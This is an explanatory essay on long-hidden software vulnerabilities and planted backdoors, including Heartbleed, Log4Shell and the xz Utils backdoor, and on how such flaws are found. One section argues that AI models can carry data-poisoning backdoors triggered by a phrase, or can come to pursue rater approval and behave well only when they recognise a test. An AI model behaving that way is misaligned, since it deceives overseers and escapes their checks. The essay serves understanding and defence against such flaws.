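# Long-undiscovered software vulnerabilities and backdoors, and what they imply for finding hidden flaws in AI systems

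## What a latent flaw is and how people look for one

A latent flaw is a defect in a working system that the people responsible for the system have not noticed. Software contains many of them, and some turn out to be both serious and very old. The old ones are puzzling because many were in open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and in programs that millions of machines run every day.

In August 2026 the researcher Jérémy Jean posted a one-line correction to the firewall code in Linux, the operating system kernel used by most web servers and every Android phone. The Hacker News' *Critical 21-Year-Old Linux Kernel Flaw Lets Attackers Bypass Firewalls* (2026) traces the faulty line to a kernel release from January 2006.

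Large packets of internet traffic travel in fragments, which the firewall reassembles before deciding whether to let the packet through. During reassembly, it stores the position of one header field in a variable that can't hold a number above 255. Normal packets stay below that limit, but an attacker can pad the headers until the field sits at, say, byte 300. The stored position then wraps round to 44 (300 minus 256), and the kernel overwrites the wrong byte. After that, the firewall's record of the packet differs from what the kernel delivers. In Jean's example, the firewall records traffic for port 53, which is used for domain-name lookups and which many firewalls leave open, but the contents arrive at port 9999, which the owner may have meant to block.

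At least one flaw reported in 2026 had lasted longer than twenty years. *A 32-Year-Old Bug Walks Into A Telnet Server* (Hudson, 2026) describes a flaw from 1994 in the GNU project's telnet server, a program that lets people log in to a computer remotely. An attacker can exploit the flaw without a password.

### Mistakes and plants

Both of these are vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that an attacker could use to make it do something its owners do not want. The official definition, which the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) reproduces in *Vulnerabilities* (2022), requires harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. That excludes the many bugs that merely annoy people. A vulnerability can receive an entry, known as a CVE, in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Each entry has an identifier, so people can be sure they mean the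 same flaw. Most studies count CVEs, although one CVE sometimes covers several related mistakes.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about, whether or not someone else does. Usage varies, and CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, avoids the term in its guidance.

A backdoor is a hidden way in, or a hidden behaviour, that someone put into a system on purpose. Thomas and Francillon (2018), in *Backdoors*, found that the term had no rigorous definition and set out to supply one. They also noted that people still made the vast majority of real discoveries through laborious manual analysis. A crude backdoor may be just a secret user name and password written into the program. *Shut that door*, from BCS, the British professional body for computing, mentions a popular commercial database that carried one for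 seven years before anybody noticed.

Security researchers have long distinguished accidental flaws from intentional ones. In *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) documented 50 real flaws and classified flaws by how they entered a system, at what stage of development, and in which component. According to the summary in *A Software Flaw Taxonomy*, they first divided flaws by whether they were inadvertent or intentional. They then subdivided the intentional flaws, because a designer can add a feature in good faith that directly creates a vulnerability.

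Whether a flaw was planted or accidental is a fact about its history, and the code may not reveal it. In early 1999, people quickly spotted a malicious addition to TCP wrappers, a network security tool. In *The Myth of Open Source Security* (2000), the security researcher John Viega disagreed with those who took this as proof that open code keeps such things out. He thought it proved very little, because the addition was glaringly out of place. A well-made plant looks like an ordinary bug, and intruders had once broken into the site that distributed wu-ftpd, a popular file server. Viega asked who could rule out that one of wu-ftpd's recently discovered memory errors dated from that break-in.

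Whether a flaw was accidental or planted matters a good deal to anyone searching for it, because someone who plants a flaw can design it to survive review. Whoever planted the backdoor in xz Utils could study the project's tests and reviewers first. One engineer discovered the backdoor after looking into a half-second delay.

### The life of a vulnerability

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) divides a vulnerability's life into four phases. The last column below applies these phases to the firewall flaw.

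| Phase | Begins when | Ends when | The firewall flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a change introduces the flaw | somebody finds it | January 2006 to an unknown date |
| 2 | somebody finds it | the public learns of it | unknown date to 22 August 2026 |
| 3 | the public learns of it | a fix appears | no time: Jean's patch was the announcement |
| 4 | a fix appears | every affected machine has it | still running on 3 December 2026 |

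Detection latency (Phase 1) is the time from the introduction of a flaw to its first discovery by anyone. It is what we would most like to know about latent flaws, but usually nobody can measure it, because people who find a flaw don't have to tell anyone. Jean may have found the firewall flaw a day before he posted the patch, and somebody else may have found it in 2010 and kept quiet. It is also unclear how the flaw was found, because the patch credits help from Codex, an AI coding tool, without specifying whether Codex found the bug, wrote the fix or checked it.

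Code lifetime, the time from the change that introduced a vulnerability to the change that fixed it, is easier to measure because programmers' version-control systems record the dates of both changes. It covers Phases 1 to 3, and for the firewall flaw it was about twenty years and seven months. Since nobody deliberately fixes a flaw before finding it, code lifetime is an upper limit on detection latency.

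Developers sometimes fix a flaw by accident. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe a Linux memory error that was introduced in 2015 and removed about a year later, when someone tidied the surrounding code without labelling the change a security fix. A new feature reintroduced the error six months after that, and it was properly fixed within a month. They count all of this as one lifetime, from the first faulty change to the last repair. They also ignore the delay between writing a change and merging it, which is typically about twenty days and hardly matters when the average lifetime is around four years.

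Phase 2 is the period of zero-day attacks, and its danger depends on the finder's intentions. A well-meaning finder can tell the maintainers privately and publish only once a fix is ready, which eliminates Phase 3. With the firewall flaw, attackers could study the details for three months while most users had no update to install, even though Phase 3 nominally took no time. The details were on a public mailing list from 22 August, but the maintainers merged the patch only on 19 October, and updates for the stable versions of the kernel began to ship in late November. On 3 December The Hacker News found Debian's stable releases still vulnerable, Ubuntu still evaluating its kernels, and no confirmed attacks.

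### Four ways to search code

People can discover flaws by luck. CERT/CC counts it as discovery when a security-aware person notices that something seems out of place while using a system. People who search on purpose mostly rely on four methods, often in combination.

The oldest method is to read the code. In a well-run project, a second programmer reads each change before it goes in, and someone occasionally reviews older code for security. A human reader can in principle catch any kind of flaw, including a design that makes no sense, but attention is limited. Viega (2004), in *Open Source Security*, observed that line-by-line reading is often not feasible because nobody can hold a large code base in mind in detail, so reviewers start from whatever their tools have flagged. Readers tend to miss flaws whose parts lie far apart. Two memory errors in version 5 of Kerberos, a widely used login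 system, were exploitable only together, and a reader who saw only one could reasonably have passed over it. Readers also miss small mistakes in dull code, such as the one header-position variable in the firewall code that had the wrong type.

Static analysis uses a program to examine source code without running it and list suspicious places. The simplest form is a text search for functions known to be risky. More elaborate tools trace where a value from outside could end up. BCS suggests searching for variables that look like user names or passwords, which could have exposed the database backdoor. Static analysis is weak where no general pattern separates flawed code from correct code, as when code does exactly what its author intended but the author misunderstood what ought to happen. Broad rules also flag harmless code. A rule against putting a large number into a small variable would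 match the faulty firewall line along with many harmless ones, and somebody has to judge every warning. Reviewers can also dismiss real flaws. Viega reports that a tool had marked one of the wu-ftpd errors as potentially exploitable, but researchers studied it for a couple of days and decided that no one could exploit it. Over a year later, an expert audit proved them wrong.

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. Most modern fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and vary those further. A program that misuses memory often keeps running normally, so testers add a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program when the misuse happens. Each sanitizer covers one kind of error. In the Linux kernel, KASAN reports access to memory outside the permitted bounds, while KMSAN reports the use of memory before anything has been written to it.

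The firewall flaw shows a limit of fuzzing. Syzbot, an automated system that continuously fuzzes the Linux kernel, came very close to finding it in July 2025. A patch note that de Bruijn (2025) quoted on the kernel's networking mailing list describes a syzbot packet with very long headers, which overflowed a 16-bit field elsewhere in the network code. The firewall's 8-bit variable had the same weakness and stayed in place for another year. One likely reason is that the wrapped position still falls inside the packet's own headers, so the kernel overwrites the wrong byte but stays within permitted memory, and a bounds checker does not report an error. An AI agent that assessed Jean's patch for fuzzing classified the flaw as an out-of-bounds access of the kind KASAN detects (syzbot's *AI Trajectory*, 2026), but that does not fit Jean's description. Fuzzing is also poor at reaching code behind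 a narrow condition. A random guess at a 16-byte secret key succeeds with probability 1 in 2^128, so random inputs will in practice never open a backdoor that requires one.

In a paid audit, a company or foundation hires specialists for an agreed period to examine a program by reading its code, using tools and running their own tests. An audit uncovered old errors in wu-ftpd, a program of under 8,000 lines. Earlier auditors and many hackers had already examined it without announcing any of those errors. Audits also miss flaws outside the agreed scope, and their results go out of date as programmers change the code.

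### Linus's law

Many people in the open-source world had a reason to think that flaws would be found without special effort. In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of his book *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999), the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He named this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. His more careful version holds that with enough beta-testers and co-developers, someone will identify almost every problem quickly, and the fix will be obvious to someone. Torvalds corrected an earlier wording, telling Raymond that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge. Raymond agreed, but maintained that both steps tend to happen fast.

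Raymond's argument rests on variety. More users stress a program in more ways, and each co-developer brings different tools and habits, so a hard bug is more likely to be easy for someone. Raymond did not use the following formula, but it makes the assumption of independence explicit. If each of *n* people notices a flaw with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 0.001 and 10,000 people, that is about 1 in 22,000.

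In these terms, Viega's objection is that the true *n* is far smaller than it looks. Mailman, his program for running mailing lists, contained glaring security holes for three years, left from before he knew much about security. Anyone with a standard text-search command and a little knowledge could have found them in seconds. People installed Mailman thousands of times and Red Hat included it in a commercial product, but nobody reported the holes. Each user apparently assumed that somebody else had checked the code. If only 100 of the 10,000 people read the relevant code, the formula gives a 90 percent chance that the flaw survives. Independence is doubtful too, because programmers mostly read the part they want to change, while thinking about a new feature.

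Others have since made the same distinction. *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*, a post on the programming blog Coding Horror, separates "usage eyeballs" from "development eyeballs". Schneier (2020), in *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure*, points out that anyone can evaluate open code, but that doesn't mean anyone has. None of this makes secrecy the better policy, and Viega thought that the security advantages of open code far outweighed any help it gave to attackers.

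Raymond was writing about bugs in general. Others made the stronger claim that openness makes software secure, including the security firm TruSecure in a paper that Red Hat commissioned. Microsoft's *Linus's Law aka Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow* (2006) quotes that paper to dispute it, though Microsoft sold a competing system. Raymond's own evidence does not support the stronger claim. He argued that if the law were false, Linux should have collapsed under its undiscovered deep bugs, but it ran for months or years without stopping. That is decent evidence about bugs that users notice. The firewall flaw crashed no machines, and ordinary traffic passed correctly for twenty years, so users had no symptom to report, however many users there were.

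Direct tests of Linus's law are rare. *OSS Myths and Facts* (Iimura, Kamei and colleagues, 2024) tested it on two large Apache projects and found a median of about 87 days to resolve a vulnerability. That figure counts from the report, so it leaves out the time taken to find the flaw, which Torvalds called the bigger challenge. The law also predicts nothing until someone specifies how many reviewers are enough, because a defender can always reply that too few people had looked at the code containing an old flaw.

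### How an AI model differs from a program

A flaw in an ordinary program is in a specific part of the code. A programmer typed the faulty firewall line, version control recorded when, and Jean fixed it by changing the type of one variable. An AI model has no comparable line to find and change. The software that runs the model can have ordinary vulnerabilities, but the model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, that no person chose. A training program sets the weights by giving the model an example, measuring how far the output is from the desired one, shifting the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeating this an enormous number of times. Anyone with a copy of the resulting file can open it, but almost nobody learns anything by doing so, because a single weight rarely corresponds to a rule that a person could check.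 Researchers can so far explain only parts of what such networks compute.

A model can still contain a latent flaw. It may fail on rare inputs that neither training nor testing covered, much as the firewall failed on chains of headers that normal traffic does not contain. An attacker can also plant a backdoor by slipping chosen examples into the training data, so that the model behaves normally until a particular phrase or circumstance triggers it. A reviewer would have no suspicious line of code to find.

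The remaining possibility, an unintended objective, has no close counterpart in ordinary software. Developers reward the behaviour they can observe, and a model may come to pursue something that merely coincided with what they wanted during training, such as the approval of the people who rate its answers rather than the accuracy of those answers. Such an objective counts as an inadvertent flaw in Landwehr and colleagues' scheme, because nobody plants it. But if the model could recognise a test and behaved well for that reason, the flaw would be hard to find in the same way that a planted one is.

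## How Heartbleed and Log4Shell went unnoticed

Heartbleed and Log4Shell are probably the best-known accidental flaws in open-source software. Anyone could read the code, and a large part of the internet ran it, so both bear directly on Linus's law. Heartbleed was a missing check on a number, which a tool could have found. Log4Shell came from several features that each worked as intended, so there was very little for a tool to detect.

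### A length that nobody checked

OpenSSL is a free library that programs use to encrypt connections, including those to secure websites. On 31 December 2011 the project added a feature called the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that the other end of a connection is still there. The first computer sends a short text, and the second sends the same text back.

In 2014 Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, reconstructed how the bug worked and who knew about it when. A heartbeat request consists of one byte for the message type, two bytes that state the length of the text, the text itself, and at least 16 bytes of random padding. An honest request might contain "hello" and state a length of 5. Suppose an attacker sends "hello" but states a length of 64,000. A vulnerable server then does the following:

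1. It stores the request, which is 24 bytes long, in memory.
2. It reads the number 64,000 from the length field and sets aside room for a reply of that size.
3. It copies 64,000 bytes into the reply, starting at the "h". The first 5 are "hello" and the next 16 are the padding. The other 63,979 are whatever the server's memory happens to hold after that.
4. It sends all of this to the attacker.

The extra bytes might be junk, or they might include another visitor's password or the private key that proves the site's identity. The attacker can't choose which part of memory comes back, but can repeat the request as often as they like. A repaired server compares the claimed length of the text with the size of the message it received. A text of 64,000 bytes needs a message of at least 64,019 bytes, so the server ignores the request if it has received only 24.

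The faulty code shipped in OpenSSL 1.0.1 on 14 March 2012. Neel Mehta of Google found the bug on 21 March 2014. Google patched its own servers that day and told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, found the bug independently on 2 April. Once the OpenSSL team knew that two groups had found the bug, they decided to publish a fix, which came out on 7 April. The code lifetime was about two years and three months, much shorter than the twenty years of the Linux firewall flaw.

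Schneier (2014), in *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, called the near-simultaneous discoveries an odd coincidence. Serious bugs in two other encryption libraries had come to light early that year, which drew attention to this kind of code and may have led to both discoveries. Mehta later said he had been auditing OpenSSL line by line, while Codenomicon used a fuzzer.

### Who had read the code

Robin Seggelmann, a doctoral student in Germany and a co-author of the heartbeat standard, wrote the faulty code. "I missed validating a variable containing a length," he told a newspaper (reprinted in Los Angeles Times, 2014). He gave the interview partly to counter rumours that he had planted a backdoor. Stephen Henson, a member of OpenSSL's core team, also missed the error when he reviewed the change before it was added.

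The Register (2014) suggested that perhaps only these two people had ever studied the change to OpenSSL, a library of 429,699 lines. Schneier wrote that thousands of large companies used OpenSSL for free and that none took the time to review the code after its release. That is hard to establish, because someone who reads code and sees nothing wrong leaves no record. Security researchers did find and publish flaws in other parts of OpenSSL in those years. We know only that nobody reported the heartbeat bug for two years, not how many people read the code.

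Henson, one of the people who knew OpenSSL best, reviewed the code and missed the bug, although Durumeric and colleagues thought a code review would likely have uncovered it. A reviewer looking only for unchecked lengths might have done better, but OpenSSL had nobody to spare for that.

The OpenSSL Software Foundation, which raised money for the project, received about $2,000 a year in donations. ACM Queue calculated that this would buy roughly 20 hours of a good programmer's time for more than half a million lines of code. That calculation excludes the foundation's main income, contract work worth somewhat less than $1 million a year, but customers mostly paid for new features or government certification and hardly ever for reviewing old code. Henson was the only person working on OpenSSL full time. According to ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another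 Heartbleed*, the foundation's president, Steve Marquess, asked for enough money to employ half a dozen people. Donations in the first week or so after the disclosure totaled about $9,000.

On 24 April 2014 the Linux Foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund for neglected software that much of the internet relies on. Thirteen companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, each pledged $100,000 a year for three years, for a combined $3.9 million. The Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere* reports that the fund paid Henson and another maintainer, Andy Polyakov, and made possible the OpenSSL team's first meeting in 15 years. The fund also spent $95,000 on an audit of OpenSSL.

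Lack of money explains fairly well why OpenSSL's own team didn't find the bug, but it doesn't explain as well why OpenSSL's users didn't. Google, Yahoo and Netflix all ran vulnerable servers, and any of them could easily have paid for a review of the heartbeat code.

### Why the tools missed it

Heartbleed rarely crashed a server, because the bytes after the request usually belonged to the same program, and the operating system lets a program read its own memory. A fuzzer therefore needed a sanitizer to find the bug. An older memory checker, Valgrind, could detect such errors but made programs about twenty times slower, a serious handicap for fuzzing, which depends on millions of runs. The newer AddressSanitizer slowed them by a factor of about 1.8.

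Static analysis had a different difficulty. To flag the faulty copy, a tool has to work out that the length came from an untrusted sender, and OpenSSL assembled that length from two separate bytes deep inside its message handling. Coverity, a widely used commercial analyser, did not report the bug. Its makers responded within days of the disclosure by trying a simple new rule that treats numbers assembled in this way as untrusted, and Coverity then found the bug.

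A year after Heartbleed's disclosure, the journalist and security researcher Hanno Böck tested whether fuzzing could have found it. Böck (2015), in *How Heartbleed could've been found*, used Address Sanitizer and a free fuzzer called american fuzzy lop (afl), and tried to use no specific knowledge of the bug. Most of the work was connecting afl to OpenSSL. At the time, afl could only give a program input as files, while heartbeats travel over a network connection, so Böck wrote a small program in which two copies of OpenSSL exchanged messages in memory. The program saved each message of their opening exchange as a file and could substitute an altered file on the next run.

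He gave afl the first message, an ordinary greeting from a client to a server. About six hours later, the sanitizer stopped the program when the function that handles heartbeats tried to read 32,768 bytes from a 17,736-byte block of memory.

Changing only two bytes turns the greeting into an attack. The byte that marks the message as a greeting must instead mark it as a heartbeat, and a byte that is then read as part of the length must become large. A fuzzer that changed bytes blindly would have to make both changes at once. afl keeps the first change as soon as it reaches the heartbeat code, so it can look for the second separately. The sanitizer would report the flaw only if the false length ran past the end of the block. A smaller false length would still leak leftovers from earlier messages, but the sanitizer would miss it because the program was allowed to read that block.

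Kostya Serebryany reproduced the result in less time with his own fuzzer. Wheeler had speculated in an earlier essay that this combination of tools could have found Heartbleed, and called the confirmation "really important" (Wheeler, 2015).

The experiment shows that the tools of 2015 could find the bug in six hours, but it is weaker evidence of what could have been found in 2013. Böck pointed out that afl was barely known when Heartbleed came to light, and that he had failed to make an earlier version work with Address Sanitizer. He also knew that this version of OpenSSL contained a serious bug somewhere in its handling of network messages. Somebody fuzzing in 2013 would have had hundreds of programs to choose from and would not have known that six hours would be enough.

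Michal Zalewski (mz, 2015), who wrote afl, asked on a security mailing list why nobody had done this sooner, whether the set-up had been too counterintuitive, and whether he could fix that. Seth Arnold of Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, replied that Böck's trick was clever but did not scale far beyond the opening exchanges of a handful of protocols. Codenomicon's engineers had built their successful, specialised fuzzer around the rules of this particular protocol.

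### What the scans found

Durumeric and colleagues estimated that, among the million most popular websites, between 24 and about 55 percent of those offering encrypted connections were vulnerable when Heartbleed was disclosed. They had to estimate because they began scanning two days later, when many large sites had already patched. For the upper limit, they multiplied the share of these sites that supported heartbeats (60 percent) by the share of those that ran server software known to be affected (91 percent). For the lower limit, they counted only sites that ran affected server software and supported two other features introduced in the same OpenSSL release. At least 44 of the 100 most popular sites had been vulnerable.

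The largest sites patched quickly. After 22 hours only five of the top 100 were still vulnerable, and after 48 hours none were. Among encrypted sites in the top million, 11 percent were still vulnerable after two days and 3 percent after almost two months, with little progress after the first two weeks. Many administrators also misunderstood what they had to fix. A stolen key keeps working after the software is patched, so a site had to replace both its key and the certificate issued for that key. Of the sites still vulnerable after two days, only 10 percent replaced their certificates within a month, and 14 percent of those kept the old key, which made the replacement useless.

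The scanner wrongly recorded a machine as safe when a test timed out, because it labelled every machine "not vulnerable" until a test showed otherwise. The researchers noticed the error because some machines appeared to go from safe to vulnerable between scans. They estimated that the scanner had wrongly cleared between 6.5 and 10.5 percent of machines.

To learn whether anyone had exploited Heartbleed before the disclosure, the researchers searched stored network traffic for the telltale messages. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had complete records for February and March of both 2012 and 2013, and from late January 2014 onwards. A second research centre had records from February 2014, and a decoy server on Amazon's cloud had been recording since November 2013. None of these records contained an attack from before the disclosure. The first attack arrived 21 and a half hours afterwards,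 and the researchers eventually counted 5,948 attempts from 692 machines.

This is good evidence that nobody was scanning the internet at large for Heartbleed during those months. It doesn't rule out a careful attacker who went after a few chosen targets, or anyone who was active in the long gaps between the records. Press reports in April 2014, based on anonymous sources, alleged that the US National Security Agency had known of the bug for most of its life, which the agency denied. Heartbleed's detection latency was at most two years and nearly three months, the time until Mehta's discovery, but nobody outside intelligence agencies can rule out that someone found it much sooner.

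### How a line of text could take over a server

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to keep logs, such as records of failed logins. By December 2021, almost 7,000 open-source projects depended on it. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) reconstructs the history of the Log4j flaw now called Log4Shell. The board was a US government panel that investigated major security incidents, and this was its first case.

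Log4j can fill in placeholders, replacing certain expressions in braces with values such as the version of Java in use. In July 2013 a volunteer requested a new kind of placeholder and supplied the code for it. It would fetch values through JNDI, Java's standard interface for looking things up by name in a directory, such as a company's list of user accounts. The Log4j team reviewed the code and accepted it on 18 July.

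Log4j also filled in placeholders inside the messages it was logging, and those messages often contained text typed by strangers. The attack worked like this:

1. The attacker enters a placeholder where a server is likely to log it, for instance as a user name. The placeholder requests a JNDI lookup and gives the address of a directory server that the attacker runs.
2. The login fails, and the program passes the user name to Log4j for the record.
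3. Log4j finds the placeholder and has JNDI look up the address.
4. The attacker's server answers that a particular piece of code has to build the requested object, and says where to download that code.
5. Java downloads the code and runs it.

The attacker's code now has all the permissions of the program that was writing the log entry. The attack required no password and no mistake by any user, and the National Vulnerability Database gave the vulnerability the highest possible severity score, 10.0.

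Log4Shell arose from a combination of deliberate features, with no programming slip like the missing check in OpenSSL. Log4j was supposed to replace placeholders, the volunteer had asked for JNDI lookups because they were useful, and the rest was standard Java. Muñoz and Mirosh's *A Journey from JNDI/LDAP Manipulation to Remote Code Execution Dream Land* explains that a JNDI lookup accepts a full address, which overrides any trusted server the program's owner has configured. Java's documentation described how a directory could name the code that builds an object. At one layer of JNDI, Java would fetch such code from a remote machine, and no setting could turn this off. Later versions of Java restricted the downloading, which blocked the simplest form of the attack, but attackers could often get the same result with code already on the server.

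### Five years of public warning

Muñoz and Mirosh, of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, presented their paper in August 2016 at Black Hat, one of the largest security conferences. They had started from malware that used JNDI to bypass a protection in web browsers, so criminals or spies knew part of the technique by 2015. They concluded that an attacker who controls what a program looks up through JNDI can run any code on the machine doing the lookup, which is how Log4Shell works. The trade publication eWeek covered the talk within a week in *HPE Warns of JNDI Java Injection Flaws* (2016), and the Cyber Safety Review Board lists related public research from 2015, 2017 and 2019.

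Log4j's lookup feature had been in public code for three years when the two men gave their talk, and more than five years passed after the talk before anyone reported the vulnerability. One plausible reason is that few people knew about both JNDI attacks and Log4j's lookups. Security researchers who knew about the attacks might not have expected a logging library to perform lookups. The volunteers who maintained Log4j knew about the lookups, but would have had to follow research on attacks against other software to see the danger.

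The board concluded that a focused review in 2013 could have caught the flaw if the reviewer had enough experience with the security implications of JNDI, and that the volunteers had no access to such a person. This seems a little optimistic, because the reviewer would have had to recognize in 2013 what researchers presented at Black Hat in 2016 as a new type of vulnerability. A second review after that talk would have been much more likely to find the flaw. But projects review changes as they come in, and they don't normally return to code accepted three years earlier when a new kind of attack appears.

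Log4j's developers told the board that automated security testing would not have caught the flaw, although an extensive audit might have. They were probably right about the testing available at the time. A sanitizer would not have flagged the flaw because the program never misused its memory. A fuzzer would have had to generate a valid placeholder, and the test setup would have had to detect the program contacting an unfamiliar server and treat that as an error. A static analysis rule for outside text reaching a JNDI lookup was conceivable after 2016, but someone would have had to write it and run it on Log4j with logged messages marked as outside text.

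On 24 November 2021 a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j. The flaw had been in the code for more than eight years and four months. Apache develops its software in the open, so from 29 November anyone could watch the developers working on the repair. They committed a fix on 5 December and posted a test version the next day. On 9 December a Chinese security company, BoundaryX, published a partly blacked-out picture of a working attack. Its post analysed the test version, so the board thought it reasonable to suppose that the company, or someone connected to it, had worked out the flaw from the fix, but couldn't confirm this. Apache brought the official release forward to 10 December. Five days after the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second.

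The board, which had access to classified information, also looked for earlier attacks. It found one instance, on 1 and 2 December, which appeared to be somebody testing the Alibaba engineer's demonstration. That is somewhat reassuring, but the board noted that many organisations collect no information on Log4j attacks.

When many people examine code, they do seem to find bugs quickly if someone has told them where to look. After Log4Shell drew attention to Log4j, researchers found more flaws, and by 28 December Apache had assigned identifiers to four further vulnerabilities, three of which could let an attacker run code. Similarly, after Shellshock, a flaw in the command interpreter Bash, was discovered in 2014, Zalewski used afl to find two variants of it.

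### Other old accidents

The table gives four more accidental flaws in widely used open-source software. Ages run from the faulty change to the public disclosure.

| Flaw | Introduced | Disclosed | Age | Finder | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shellshock, in Bash | August 1989 | September 2014 | 25 years | Stéphane Chazelas | thinking about risky behaviour in software, without reading Bash's code |
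| Weak keys, in Debian's version of OpenSSL | September 2006 | May 2008 | 1 year 8 months | Luciano Bello | unclear |
| "Baron Samedit", in sudo | July 2011 | January 2021 | 9 years 6 months | the security firm Qualys | expert audit |
| "PwnKit", in polkit | May 2009 | January 2022 | 12 years 8 months | Qualys | expert audit |

Shellshock resembles Log4Shell. Bash could receive small functions from other programs through environment variables, which are named pieces of text that one program passes to another. It also ran any commands that followed the function. In 1989 the text came from the same user who was running Bash, so for the first years there was arguably not much of a vulnerability to find. Later, web servers began to pass text from visitors to Bash in the same way, which allowed visitors to run commands on the server.

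The Debian flaw began when a Debian maintainer tried to fix Valgrind warnings that OpenSSL was using memory before anything had been written to it. The maintainer asked about the problem on an OpenSSL mailing list, got an encouraging answer, and removed the lines responsible. One of those lines also fed in nearly all the randomness that OpenSSL used to make keys. According to Durumeric and colleagues, the number of possible keys fell to a few hundred thousand, so an attacker could generate them all. The programs kept working and the keys looked random, so users saw no sign of a problem.

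Sudo and polkit let ordinary users run selected commands with an administrator's powers, and the flaw in each let any local user gain those powers without permission. In sudo, a backslash at the end of a command's text could make sudo write past the end of a block of memory. The faulty program in polkit didn't check that its caller had supplied at least one argument. The programmer Ryan Mallon noticed the missing check in 2013 and wrote about it publicly, but he didn't find a way to exploit it, and the flaw remained for another eight years. Researchers had similarly misjudged one of the wu-ftpd errors.

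### What famous cases leave out

Writers return to Heartbleed and Log4Shell because they were severe, widespread and embarrassingly old, so they aren't a random sample of flaws. Heartbleed was also well publicized. Codenomicon bought the domain name heartbleed.com two days before the fix came out, and the bug had a logo by the time most people heard of it. When a reviewer spots an unchecked length before release, the only trace may be a comment on a mailing list. We therefore can't tell from Heartbleed whether reviewers catch half of all mistakes like Seggelmann's or 99 out of 100.

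Explanations drawn from such cases are just as hard to check. After Heartbleed, many people blamed a lack of money, but underfunded projects that had no disaster don't get written about, so there is nothing to compare OpenSSL with. Log4j's flaw lasted six years longer than OpenSSL's, even though Log4j belonged to a foundation that the Cyber Safety Review Board praised for its clear procedures for vetting, testing and approving code.

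The finders' methods are also hard to interpret. Where the method is known, people found most of these flaws by reading or thinking hard, and Codenomicon's fuzzer is the exception. Experts may be better than tools at finding old flaws. But tools may also catch the flaws they can detect while those flaws are new, so few of them survive long enough to become famous.

These cases also include only flaws that somebody eventually found and made public. A mistake made in 2012 that takes thirty years to find won't appear in any table until 2042, and one that an intelligence agency found and kept secret may never appear. If all current methods miss some kind of flaw, there are no case reports of it.

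## How the xz Utils backdoor was planted and found

Unlike Heartbleed and Log4Shell, the xz Utils backdoor was planted deliberately, by someone who spent more than two years getting into a position to do it. Nearly every Linux system includes xz Utils, a free package for compressing files, and other programs use its compression library, liblzma. In February 2024 this person, by then one of the project's two maintainers, released a version of liblzma that let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers without logging in. Andres Freund, an engineer who wasn't looking for security flaws, exposed the backdoor 34 days later.

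### Two years of useful work

Lasse Collin designed the xz file format with helpers between 2005 and 2008 and went on maintaining the software without pay. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what happened next from emails and the project's record of changes. Cox led the development of Google's Go programming language for more than a decade.

On 29 October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a first patch, which added a small settings file for text editors. More patches followed, and they look fine in hindsight. Collin first merged one in February 2022.

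That April, other accounts began to complain. "Jigar Kumar" said one of Jia Tan's patches was still waiting, although Collin had already accepted four others. In May, "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for being slow and said Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. In June, Kumar wrote that "progress will not happen until there is new maintainer." Collin replied that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do, and that this was an unpaid hobby project. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested in the same message that Collin hand the project over. By 29 June, Collin was calling Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer.

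Cox thinks the complaining accounts were probably fakes. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Collin had little reason to suspect this at the time. Leventhal and Cantrill (2024), two engineers who interviewed Freund on their podcast *Oxide and Friends*, found Kumar entirely believable. Leventhal had met dozens of people like him in open-source projects, and Freund, who helps maintain the database PostgreSQL, had seen people behave worse.

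Jia Tan could change the code directly by the end of December 2022 and published a first release in March 2023. Some of that year's changes look suspicious only in retrospect, because a reviewer who questioned any one of them would have got a reasonable answer. In March Jia Tan changed the settings of Google's fuzzing service for open-source software so that reports of bugs in xz would come to them. In June an account called Hans Jansen contributed a feature that picks the fastest version of a checksum routine when a program starts, and the backdoor later depended on it. In July Jia Tan switched that feature off in the fuzzing builds, claiming it was incompatible with AddressSanitizer. Cox allows that this may have been innocent.

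### Hiding the code

The attacker targeted sshd, the OpenSSH program that lets administrators log in to a server remotely. In *Open-Source Supply Chain Security*, a lecture at MIT, Cox (2026) retold the attack as a chain of goals. OpenSSH seemed well run, so taking it over would have been hard. But Debian, Fedora and some other Linux distributions modify sshd so that it can report to systemd, the program that starts and supervises services. The modified sshd loads a systemd library, which in turn loaded liblzma. As a result, sshd was running a compression library that had one overworked maintainer and that OpenSSH's developers had never asked for.

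Part of the malicious code was only in the release archives. People who package software for Linux usually start from an archive that the maintainer prepares, while people who follow a project's development read the repository. Archives normally contain extra build scripts, so a file missing from the repository doesn't look suspicious. Jia Tan's archives contained an altered copy of a standard build script. Cox's *The xz attack shell script* (2024) describes the alterations as fairly plausible. The altered script had a higher version number, an updated copyright year and a handful of obscure new lines in a file that was already hard to read.

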